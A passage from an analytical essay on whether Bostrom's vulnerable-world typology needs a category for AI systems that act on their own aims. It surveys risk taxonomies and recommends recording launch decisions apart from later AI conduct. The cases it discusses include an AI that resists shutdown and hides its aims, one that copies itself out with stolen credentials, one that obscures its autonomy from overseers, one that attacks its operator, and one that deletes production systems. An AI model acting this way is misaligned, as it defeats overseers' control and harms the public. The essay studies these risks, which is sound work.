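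In *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, Kilian (2024) also argues that the "standard actor-centric framework must expand". The paper opens with a story that resembles Case A on a small scale. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel described a simulated drone that attacked its own operator because the operator could stop it from attacking targets. The Air Force said the next day that this was only a thought experiment. Kilian treats the story as a familiar kind of technical failure and moves on to wider forces.

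Kilian divides structural risks into those that begin with social structures, those that begin with AI systems, and dangerous feedback loops between the two. If a race leads a company to release a misaligned model before testing it properly, the risk belongs in the first group. Kilian concedes that the order of causes is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". The expanded framework gives more detail about the circumstances in which people build and release AI, but it does not add the AI to the list of actors.

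*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) warns against treating structural risk as a third category, separate from accidents and misuse. The structural perspective is mainly a way of looking at risks, so it overlaps with both categories, and asking what share of AI risk is structural makes little sense. Case A can therefore be an accident with structural causes. A commenter on the paper lists malicious intent, incompetence and bad incentives as the things that can go wrong, often in combination. The system's aim in Case A is none of these, unless a machine can have malicious intent.

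The sharpest criticism comes from Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. Krueger thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. "Misuse" is the wrong word because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, though many people will accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large personal benefit. Krueger also thinks that calling the result an accident excuses developers who should have known better.

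Several researchers defended the distinction in the discussion under Krueger's post. Steven Byrnes wanted a simple way to separate disasters that the people who switched on the AI intended from those they did not. He had found that newcomers tend to assume he means the first kind even after he repeatedly tells them he means the second. Rohin Shah pointed out that people do blame manufacturers for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, since it suggests that no person or organization was in the wrong. Rob Bensinger worried that words like "recklessness" would direct attention to developers' psychology and away from the AI's properties.

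Bensinger's worry applies to most of this debate. Krueger's argument about responsibility is persuasive, but we can know whether the company was unlucky, careless or greedy without knowing whether the system will resist correction. Both questions need answers, and calling something an "accident" doesn't answer either very well.

A comment on the essay by Clarke and Whittlestone offers a finer scale, borrowed from law. Its five grades are intent, oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of a side effect), negligence (a chance that the person should have known about) and accident. The company's conduct in Case A could fall under any of the last three, depending on what it knew. If a machine can know things in the relevant sense, the system's conduct is oblique intent, a grade missing from Torres's choice between error and terror. This scale grades the company and the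 system separately, so the whole disaster doesn't have to be classified by the state of mind of just one of them.

### A separate class for the AI's own aims

Some authors have added a class for AI that acts against everyone's wishes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The first three correspond to intentional, structural and accidental causes, respectively, and rogue AI is an "internal cause". Case A belongs under rogue AIs. If the company was racing, its launch also belongs under AI races.

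Other classifications also separate human misuse of AI from AI that acts on its own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has chapters on misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Its misalignment chapter includes the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Race dynamics, accidents and indifference appear in a separate chapter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's analysis of AI misuse covers only catastrophes that come mainly from human decisions and excludes those in which the AI clearly works against its operators' decisions.

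*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), gives the most developed reason for a separate class for AI that acts on its own. It groups risks that call for similar defenses, partly by "which actor, if any, has bad intent". The user is the adversary in misuse, and the AI is the adversary in misalignment. In a mistake, the AI does harm without knowing it, for example by overloading a power line that it does not know needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behavior or one system's alignment would not have prevented them.

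Case A is misalignment in this scheme because a system with different aims would not have locked anyone out. To guard against misalignment, Shah and colleagues want developers to treat the AI as an insider they can't trust, monitoring it and restricting its access in case training has failed. These precautions would have helped more in Case A than another round of tests.

However, the class is broader than the word "adversary" suggests. Shah and colleagues count a harm as misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle have predicted it. A lending model that is biased against minority applicants meets this definition, though nobody would call it an adversary. By contrast, a joke about death counts as a mistake, not misalignment, if the system cannot know that the user is at a funeral. The shortcuts in Case D are also misalignment, because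 training rewarded them. A reader who thinks that AI systems are never actors could therefore accept the class but reject the description of the AI as an adversary.

Shah and colleagues say less about the company's reasons for launching the system. Competitive pressure is a structural matter, and they leave such matters out of scope partly because a developer can do little about them alone. They also define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intentions, so a developer that used its own obedient system to seize power would fit neither class. They acknowledge that their list "is not a categorization", since the areas overlap and leave gaps. For example, a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights involves both misalignment and misuse.

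### Schemes with several dimensions, and schemes about people

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) scores each risk on seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a class. The "entity" dimension records whether the risk comes from humans, AI or a combination, and another dimension records intent. The other five cover whether the AI succeeds or fails at what it does, how many agents are involved, how directly causes lead to effects, who suffers, and whether the harm is a first or later consequence.

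For a sudden loss of control, Chin lists the entity as "AI" and the intent as "variable". Chin explains that the AI does not have to act intentionally, as long as it can make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe. People who disagree about machine intentions can therefore use the same scheme.

Chin's historical comparison is the 1973 coup in Chile, when the armed forces overthrew the elected government. The coup resembles Case A more closely than the arrival of an outside people does, because a government relies on its army much as the banks and ministries rely on the agent. Chin acknowledges the obvious difference that humans carried out the coup.

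Case A doesn't quite match either of Chin's entries on loss of control. In the sudden kind, an AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, while the system in Case A spends years gaining access. The gradual kind has many agents and no single defining event, while Case A has one system and a lockout. Because Chin's classification uses separate dimensions, a reader can score Case A on each one without inventing a new class for it. The scores still need care. Chin rates the reach of sudden loss of control as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mostly on those directly involved, even though that scenario ends in human extinction.

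Chin also summarizes earlier schemes, including one by Turchin and Denkenberger that sorts AI catastrophes by how advanced the AI is and whose agency is involved. The agency categories are human, AI, human and AI together, many agents, and none. Case A would fall under AI agency.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell's accountability-based scheme has no such category. In Chin's summary, two of its six types cover criminals and states that use AI as a weapon. The other four are harm for which many people share responsibility, harm that is "bigger than expected", harm that is "worse than expected", and willful indifference. Case A seems to be "worse than expected" if the company honestly misjudged its agent, and willful indifference if it knew the odds and didn't care. These labels describe what people expected, wanted or neglected, so they can identify who should answer for the disaster even if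 the system made the final decision. They do not distinguish an AI that fell short of its makers' expectations from one that deceived them.

Chin also describes a division into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment backed by many governments, uses the same division. Case A would have to be a malfunction, since nobody used the system maliciously and the harm came from that system rather than from society's general dependence on AI. But Stix and colleagues have good reason to distinguish misalignment from pure malfunctions, because a system that carries out a plan over several years is working well, even though it isn't serving its owners.

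The MIT AI Risk Repository records whether a human or an AI causes each risk. For Case A, the answer depends on whether the person filling in the entry is thinking of the launch or the lockout. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* predicted that the most severe risks would be dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization. Competitive dynamics and weaponization clearly concern human conduct, but dangerous capabilities could involve either a human user or an AI acting alone.

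### Where Case A lands

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where Case A lands | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres (2016) | Kind of agent, and error or terror | Superintelligence | Harm that the agent foresees but does not seek |
| Torres (2023) | The agent's destructive aim | None of the four aims | The system's actual aim |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | How a risk starts, grows and reaches everyone | Accident, then leverage; agency only if extinction threatens | The AI actor, if the disaster stops short of extinction |
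| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse, accident and surrounding incentives | Accident, perhaps with structural causes | The difference between a fault and an aim |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Immediate cause | Rogue AI, an internal cause | The launch, unless it also counts as part of a race |
| Critch and Russell | Human accountability | "Worse than expected" or willful indifference | The system's deception |
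| International AI Safety Report | Malicious use, malfunction or systemic risk | Malfunction | The difference between failing and pursuing another aim |
| Shah and colleagues | Suitable defenses, including who has bad intent | Misalignment | The developer's reasons for launching |
| Chin | Seven separate dimensions | Entity "AI", between sudden and gradual loss of control | A single label |

Classifications that count AI as an actor are mostly designed to identify what might resist a countermeasure. Those that leave it out are mostly designed to identify which people should have behaved differently, and they don't need an AI actor for that because people made the earlier decisions in Case A. The omission becomes a problem when someone uses the same scheme to choose defenses against the AI itself.

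The number of schemes with an AI class is weak evidence that Bostrom's typology needs one too. Most of them cover only AI, where a class for rogue systems is an obvious choice, while Bostrom's types have to cover every technology. The schemes are also not fully independent, since Chin cites both the 2023 overview and the four areas used at Google DeepMind. The more useful precedent is recording the human and machine contributions separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do this by stage, and Chin's dimensions allow it within a single risk.

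## Choosing between a wider reading and a new category

A typology can leave a case out, put one case in two classes, group cases that need different remedies, or have more classes than anyone needs. Avoiding all four problems is hard. A single class called "disasters" would cover every case without overlap, but it would not help anyone decide what to do, because different disasters need different remedies. Giving each disaster its own class would solve that problem but create too many classes.

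One reliable way to put every case in exactly one class is to ask a few questions and combine the answers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort the origins of human-caused extinction risks into six classes by combining two answers about how many people cause the harm with three about what those people knew or intended. Most unclear cases are near the boundary between few and many people, which they put at roughly a hundred thousand to a million.

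Bostrom worked from examples instead. He writes that "we can identify four types", which leaves room for others, and he added Type-0 after seeing that devastation could also happen by accident. His types can overlap, too. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention asbestos, which people used widely before they learned that it damaged health. A much deadlier asbestos would be Type-0, because the risk was hidden, and also Type-2b, because many builders would each have an incentive to do a little damage. A new type that sometimes overlapped with the existing ones would therefore be no worse than they are.

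Which similarities matter depends on the purpose of the classification. A fishing authority may group whales with tuna because people hunt both from boats, while an anatomist groups them with cows. *Putting Typologies to Work* distinguishes descriptive typologies, whose classes identify the things under study, from explanatory ones, whose classes are the outcomes to be explained. The outcome in Bostrom's scheme is always devastation, and his types describe different ways it could happen. Classifying Case A correctly therefore doesn't show how likely it is. The classification is useful mainly if the same remedy works against dangers of the same type, so a shared remedy should be the most important criterion here.

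### The argument that nothing is left over

An AI system can do harm only after people have built it and given it access to something, or have failed to secure it. Their choices seem to go wrong in only a few ways:

- They did not realize how dangerous the system was, which is Type-0.
- They wanted destruction, which puts them in the apocalyptic residual and makes the vulnerability Type-1.
- They knew about the danger and did not want the destruction, but had an incentive to go ahead. This is Type-2a if a few powerful actors made the choice and Type-2b if a great many weak ones did.

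A fifth type of actor seems impossible, because people either knew about the harm or did not, and those who knew either wanted it or did not.

Accounts of how people might lose control of AI often support this argument. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they face competition and trust the systems' judgment. *The Loss of Control Playbook* predicts that people who are careful at first will still grant AI systems more access and authority over time because it is profitable. Both accounts involve ordinary human motives that Bostrom's types already cover.

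Adding a prominent fifth type for rogue machines might also encourage people to dismiss the whole danger from AI, including the danger from people who use it. Nielsen (2025) thinks many people have already made this mistake because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible.

The argument also fits Bostrom's purpose of finding which changes to the political order would keep civilization safe. If governments and companies could reliably agree never to release a system like the one in Case A, nobody would need a term for what it does after release.

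### Two gaps in the list

The argument assumes that people who knowingly accept a danger always do so because of a bad incentive. But they might instead judge the risk worth taking, as the fully coordinated developers did in the launch example when they accepted a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The disaster could then happen without anyone having been ignorant, malicious or under pressure from a rival.

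The same thing could happen without any AI. Suppose that every government agrees to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Scientists correctly estimate a 2 per cent chance that this will devastate harvests, compared with a 10 per cent chance of equally bad harm from warming if nobody sprays. The governments go ahead, and the harvests fail. Bostrom's explanation of Type-0 only partly fits this case. The governments believed that the benefits outweighed the costs, but he adds that such actors "would be wrong", and these governments were only unlucky.

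Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no such gap, because harm that a small group foresees but does not intend has its own class, which they call "accident". A small change to Type-0 would close the gap for Bostrom too:

> Some technology carries a risk that its users overlook, underestimate or jointly accept, and its discovery leads by default to unintended devastation.

A single 2 per cent gamble would not make devastation the default outcome, so a vulnerability of this kind would need larger gambles or many small ones. In any case, the gap is not a reason to add a type for AI.

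A more important gap concerns how Bostrom distinguishes his types. Apart from Type-0, they differ in how many actors can do the damage and how common the necessary motives are.

| | Ordinary motives | Rare motives |
|---|---|---|
| A few powerful actors | Type-2a | No type |
| A great many actors | Type-2b | Type-1 |

The empty place is for a powerful actor whose motive hardly anyone shares, such as the ruler of a nuclear state who wants the world to end. Bostrom has a good reason for leaving it empty, since a motive held by one person in a million is unlikely to turn up among a handful of actors. With nine nuclear states and one decision-maker in each, the chance that at least one has such a motive would be about 1 in 110,000. He notes Daniel Ellsberg's claim that the United States delegated launch authority several levels down during the Cold War, but even a thousand officers with that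 authority would raise the chance only to about 1 in 1,000.

These calculations depend on how rare the motive is among people, which is no reason to expect it to be equally rare among machines, whose aims come from training. If developers put the chance that their most powerful system had a ruinous hidden aim at just 1 per cent, their estimate would be more than a thousand times the figure for the nine rulers. The system in Case A belongs in the empty place if Thorstad is right that few aims lead to a takeover, but moves toward Type-2a if Tarsney is right that most such systems would be tempted.

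### An opponent that adapts

Knowing how a disaster began is not always enough to classify it. Nobody would classify "easy nukes" by what the parents and teachers of the apocalyptic residual knew and wanted, because the bombers make their own decisions. Developers have much more influence over an AI system than parents have over a child, but the comparison still shows that a human origin doesn't settle how to classify a disaster.

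Suppose everyone in Case A learns the truth on the day of the lockout. No person wants the destruction, and every government is willing to cooperate. The human failings that led to the launch are gone, but the harm continues. A spreading strangelet would also keep doing harm, but the system in Case A does so because it has prepared for people's attempts to stop it.

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An agent inside an AI laboratory recognizes that its next evaluation may lead researchers to modify it or shut it down. For several weeks it submits legitimate-looking requests for extra computing power, and it uses stolen credentials to copy itself to outside machines. By the time the researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. Bostrom's types can explain why the laboratory built the agent, but not why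 isolating it fails.

An opponent like this could also prolong the danger. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability can close when someone develops an affordable protection against it. An AI system might interfere with that research, which a bomb made of glass and metal could not do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* includes a route by which highly advanced AI systems bring about humanity's vulnerability themselves. Carlsmith compares creating agents much more intelligent than people to "playing with fire". The comparison captures how the danger could spread beyond anyone's control, but not how an AI system might hide from people trying to stop it.

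Bollinger and colleagues call a rogue AI agent "a fundamentally novel category of threat actor". They point out that security analysts' existing categories, such as nation-states, criminal groups and insiders, assume human motives, speed and limits on thought and organization. Their new category excludes cases in which a person directs the AI to do harm, because the person is then the threat actor.

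Bollinger and colleagues' own method is less of a break with the past than this suggests. They describe the agent using the Diamond Model, a standard framework for analyzing computer intrusions in terms of the attacker's identity, capabilities, infrastructure and victims. Analysts designed it for human attackers, but all four headings can be used for the agent. The model fits badly in three respects, because the agent has no network of associates to trace, no ideology from which to infer its intentions, and no need to work at human speed. They also warn that calling an AI system a threat actor risks attributing human qualities to it, and they use the term only because it gives them a structured vocabulary.

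*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) goes further in reusing human categories. Theories of human crime generally hold that harm occurs when a harmful motive, the ability to act on it and a lack of effective control come together. The paper looks for similar conditions in AI systems. Bostrom's scheme has much the same conditions, with the apocalyptic residual supplying the motive, the technology the ability, and the semi-anarchic default condition the lack of control. This overlap is good evidence that a wider meaning of "actor" can be useful, though the remedies may still differ.

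Another branch of criminology has been more willing to add a class. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) treats interaction between machines as a distinct third kind, because it is the first in which no living thing takes part. This precedent offers only modest support for a new actor category. It shows that a field can add a class when a new kind of participant appears, but not that the participant requires different treatment.

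*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which divides incidents by the response they need, provides better support. Loss of control is "adversarial" if an advanced system intentionally undermines human control, and "accidental" if it has structural causes, such as long overdependence on AI, or automated systems that compete for resources until they exhaust an energy supply. Accidental incidents need something like a circuit breaker, while adversarial ones need escalating measures. A stock exchange can rely on a rule that halts trading when prices fall too fast because prices do not deliberately stay just above the limit, but a system that knew such a rule might deliberately avoid triggering it.

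### Shaping aims, policing and treaties

One way to check these arguments is to apply Bostrom's remedies to AI systems. If these systems belong among his actors, his expectations for each remedy should roughly hold for them too.

Bostrom expects little from changing what people want. Removing most of the danger from Type-1 would take something like re-engineering human nature worldwide. For Type-2b, he imagines that people become twice as willing to give up income for the common good, so that half of them give in to temptation at 2 per cent of their income instead of 1. This would prevent disaster only if the gain from the harmful act lay between those figures. He is somewhat more hopeful about Type-2a, since "safe first strike" would be much less alarming if the two powers felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

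Shaping the aims of AI systems is a central remedy because one successful change can carry over to every copy. The closest parallel in Bostrom's paper is the early period of a dangerous biotechnology, when only people in certain laboratories can use it. He thinks screening job applicants could noticeably reduce the risk during that period. A developer has more influence than an employer, who can only choose among the people who apply, because the developer helps shape the AI system itself.

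This mismatch counts against treating AI systems as just more of Bostrom's actors, but not against treating them as a technology, because on that view training a model to have good aims can be seen as ordinary product safety, like fitting brakes to a car. This training may also be a weaker remedy than it looks. Nielsen argues that much of the work on aligning AI speeds up progress toward catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies. When a company makes its own system safe, a rival can still release an unsafe one. Preventing that takes an agreement, as in Type-2a.

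Policing in Bostrom's sense targets individuals and small groups, so it fits AI systems only after some adjustment. The police in his High-tech Panopticon would not need to break encryption, because cameras worn around people's necks would record what they typed and what was on their screens. The copies in Case B cannot wear cameras, and nobody types their commands. The police could watch data centers instead, but they would be inspecting machines and the companies that rent them out rather than watching citizens.

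Bostrom defines global governance as securing cooperation between states and "other strong organizations". He calls the solution to "safe first strike" trivial once such governance exists, because an authority can prohibit every state from using the technology destructively. An authority could also prohibit every company from releasing a system like the one in Case A. Prohibiting the system from locking out the administrators would work only if somebody could enforce the ban against a system that had already defeated its owners. Bostrom's remedies therefore suit the human decisions in Cases A and B much better than what the systems do later. This doesn't contradict his account, because he says only that policing and governance together would be enough for "most vulnerabilities".

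### Reading "actor" widely

Bostrom has not offered a revision of his typology for AI, so the wordings that follow are drafts that adapt his definitions. The smallest change would keep all four types and add a definition of a word that he leaves undefined:

> An actor is a person, group or machine whose aims explain its choices, and which would choose differently if the consequences were different.

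The wider reading adds no classes and works well for two of the cases. In Case C, the user and the agent both count as actors with a destructive aim, so the vulnerability is Type-1 if such agents make mass killing easy enough. In Case D, the agents can count as the many weak actors of Type-2b, although they respond more to past training than to present incentives.

Case B is harder because the definition gives no rule for counting the copies. They look like the single powerful actor of Type-2a if they are all one actor, but more like Bostrom's "runaway mob", which is Type-2b, if each copy is a separate actor.

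The wide reading fails in Case A. The system's aim is too unusual for Type-2a and its means are too unusual for Type-1, so even if a machine counts as an actor, the system still falls in the empty place in the typology.

### Dropping "recognizably human"

A reader who accepts machines as actors might also want to change the third feature of the semi-anarchic default condition, which requires a wide and recognizably human range of motives:

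A large population of actors, which may include machines, has a wide range of motives. Many want money, power, security or the means to keep existing, and some would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

As Nielsen observes, the other two features define a civilization mostly by what it lacks. A world can lack strong policing and strong global governance no matter who lives in it. Only the clause about motives describes the inhabitants, so it is the natural one to change. The new wording would improve the hypothesis by keeping it applicable to a world in which AI agents outnumbered people.

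However, Bostrom relies on the phrase "recognizably human" to estimate roughly how many people would blow up a city, or how small a saving would tempt half the population. We know much less about the motives of a population of machines. If the clause allows any motives, it no longer supports such estimates, and it becomes unclear what a "normally motivated" actor is in the explanation of Type-2.

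A further revision could also drop "wide", to allow for copies with very similar aims, but the clause would then say almost nothing.

Most importantly, the new wording does not change how any of the four cases is classified. It changes which worlds the hypothesis covers but not the types, so Case A still does not fit any type well. The revision might be worth making for a different reason.

### Adding a type for hostile inventions

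A new type would fill the empty place directly. Here "hostile" describes what the system does to people, since it may feel no ill will toward them:

> Type-3 vulnerability: By default, some technology becomes a powerful actor with aims that nobody chose, and its pursuit of those aims makes civilizational devastation extremely likely in the semi-anarchic default condition.

Case A fits well. Case B fits if the copies are powerful together. Case C stays in Type-1 because a person chose the aim. Case D stays in Type-2b because no agent is powerful and the damage is not part of any plan.

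A type for AI systems that are hostile by default might turn out to be empty, because the systems' aims depend on how developers train them. That would not be a serious defect in this typology, since Bostrom already includes a type for easily made nuclear weapons, though nobody has found an easy way to make them.

The type would be a bigger problem if it could only ever contain AI, since Bostrom's other types apply to technology in general. Other members are conceivable, such as an engineered animal that became intelligent enough to compete with people, but far-fetched. Companies and states are inventions that act, but they are made up of people, and Type-2a already covers them. That leaves AI as the only realistic member, so the type is close to being another name for AI.

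The type's boundary is also unclear. In a second scenario, Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defense ministry that puts an AI system in charge of military supplies. The system pursues the efficiency targets it was given, departs from what commanders want, and offers justifications that satisfy its overseers but obscure how much it decides by itself. After six months the ministry cannot easily override it without disrupting operations. This closely resembles the early years of Case A. But the ministry chose the targets, and the system is only trying to meet them, so it does not clearly have "aims that nobody chose".

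The new type's most serious failure is that it groups together disasters that need different remedies. Suppose one company releases a system like the one in Case A because a rival is about to release something worse, and another does so because its tests were misleading. Both disasters would be Type-3. The first company needed an agreement with its rival, but that would not have helped the second. Bostrom's existing types distinguish the two companies, whereas the new type would do so only if each case also kept its old label.

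### Recording launch and later conduct separately

The remaining option is to keep both labels on purpose:

> Analysts should classify each vulnerability by why people adopt the technology or extend its powers. They should then record whether the technology, once in use, pursues an aim despite people's efforts to stop it.

The first part uses the four existing types, with the small repair to Type-0. The second adds one yes-or-no question, which can also be answered "unknown". For Bostrom's examples the answer is always no, since bombs, missiles, fuel and strangelets have no aims. The question therefore adds almost no work when it isn't needed.

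Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show why it is useful to label stages separately even without AI. They compare two nuclear wars. One starts when a faulty warning system reports an attack, and the nuclear winter that follows kills everyone. The other grows out of a conventional war and destroys so much that civilization never recovers, and a later, avoidable catastrophe destroys what remains. Both wars involve the same weapons, but better warning systems would have helped only with the first, while stores of knowledge and tools for rebuilding would have helped mainly with the second.

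The option also handles the ministry's supply system better. The ministry deployed the system quickly under economic and geopolitical pressure, which suggests Type-2a. To answer the second question, an investigator would check whether the system works around attempts to override it, without deciding who chose its aim. The justifications in the scenario suggest that it does, although they might just be poor explanations.

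According to Bollinger and colleagues, an Amazon Web Services coding agent was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and decided that the most efficient way was to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, which took the service down for 13 hours. The agent caused the damage by pursuing its task, but nothing in their account suggests that it resisted the people who restored the service.

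It is hard to decide where launch ends. In Case A the administrators extend the system's access for years after its release, and in Case B nobody releases the agent at all. *The Loss of Control Playbook* seems to offer a boundary in its "state of vulnerability", the point at which a system has or can obtain enough to cause a loss of control. But if an AI system can bring about that state itself, its conduct also matters before that point. It is better to separate the two parts by who decides than by date, so that people's decisions belong to the first part and the system's to the second, even if both are made in the same week.

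Some difficulties remain. Answering the second question requires evidence about aims, which a deceptive system would try to hide. For bacteria that evolve drug resistance, the answer would be no because they pursue no aim, even though doctors have to keep changing the treatment. There is also no single label to use in a headline or a law.

### The four cases under each option

Whether Cases A and B count as Type-0 or Type-2a in the last column still depends on what the developer believed and whether it was racing.

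| | Read "actor" widely | Drop "recognizably human" | Add Type-3 | Record launch and later conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: hidden aims, then a takeover | Type-2a, but without ordinary motives | The same | Type-3 | Type-0 or Type-2a; later an opponent |
| Case B: copies outside anyone's control | Type-2a or Type-2b, depending on how we count copies | The same | Type-3 | Type-0 or Type-2a; later an opponent |
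| Case C: a person sets a destructive aim | Type-1 | Type-1 | Type-1 | Type-1; later an opponent |
| Case D: many small shortcuts | Type-2b | Type-2b | Type-2b | Type-2b; no opponent |
| Main failure | No good place for Case A | Moves no case and weakens Bostrom's estimates | Hides why people launched the system | Gives no single label |

Recording launch and later conduct separately is the best of the four options. It covers every case, separates decisions that need different remedies, and adds only one question, which has a short answer. Adding Type-3 is second best. It is easier to remember, and it would be better for someone who could use only one label and cared mainly about what happens after release.

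Case C shows the advantage most clearly, because under the other three options it is only Type-1, a label that directs attention to the user. Arresting the user a week after the release would end the usual kind of Type-1 danger, since a jailed bomber can't build more bombs. But the agent in Case C would still have money, accounts and an aim, and it would work around anyone who tried to shut it down.

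The case for the separate record depends on expecting that somebody will eventually launch such a system. Bostrom's account of the world order gives little reason to believe that governments can prevent every dangerous launch, and a single failure is enough to make the second question matter. Anyone who is confident that governments can prevent them all can reasonably keep Bostrom's four types as they are.
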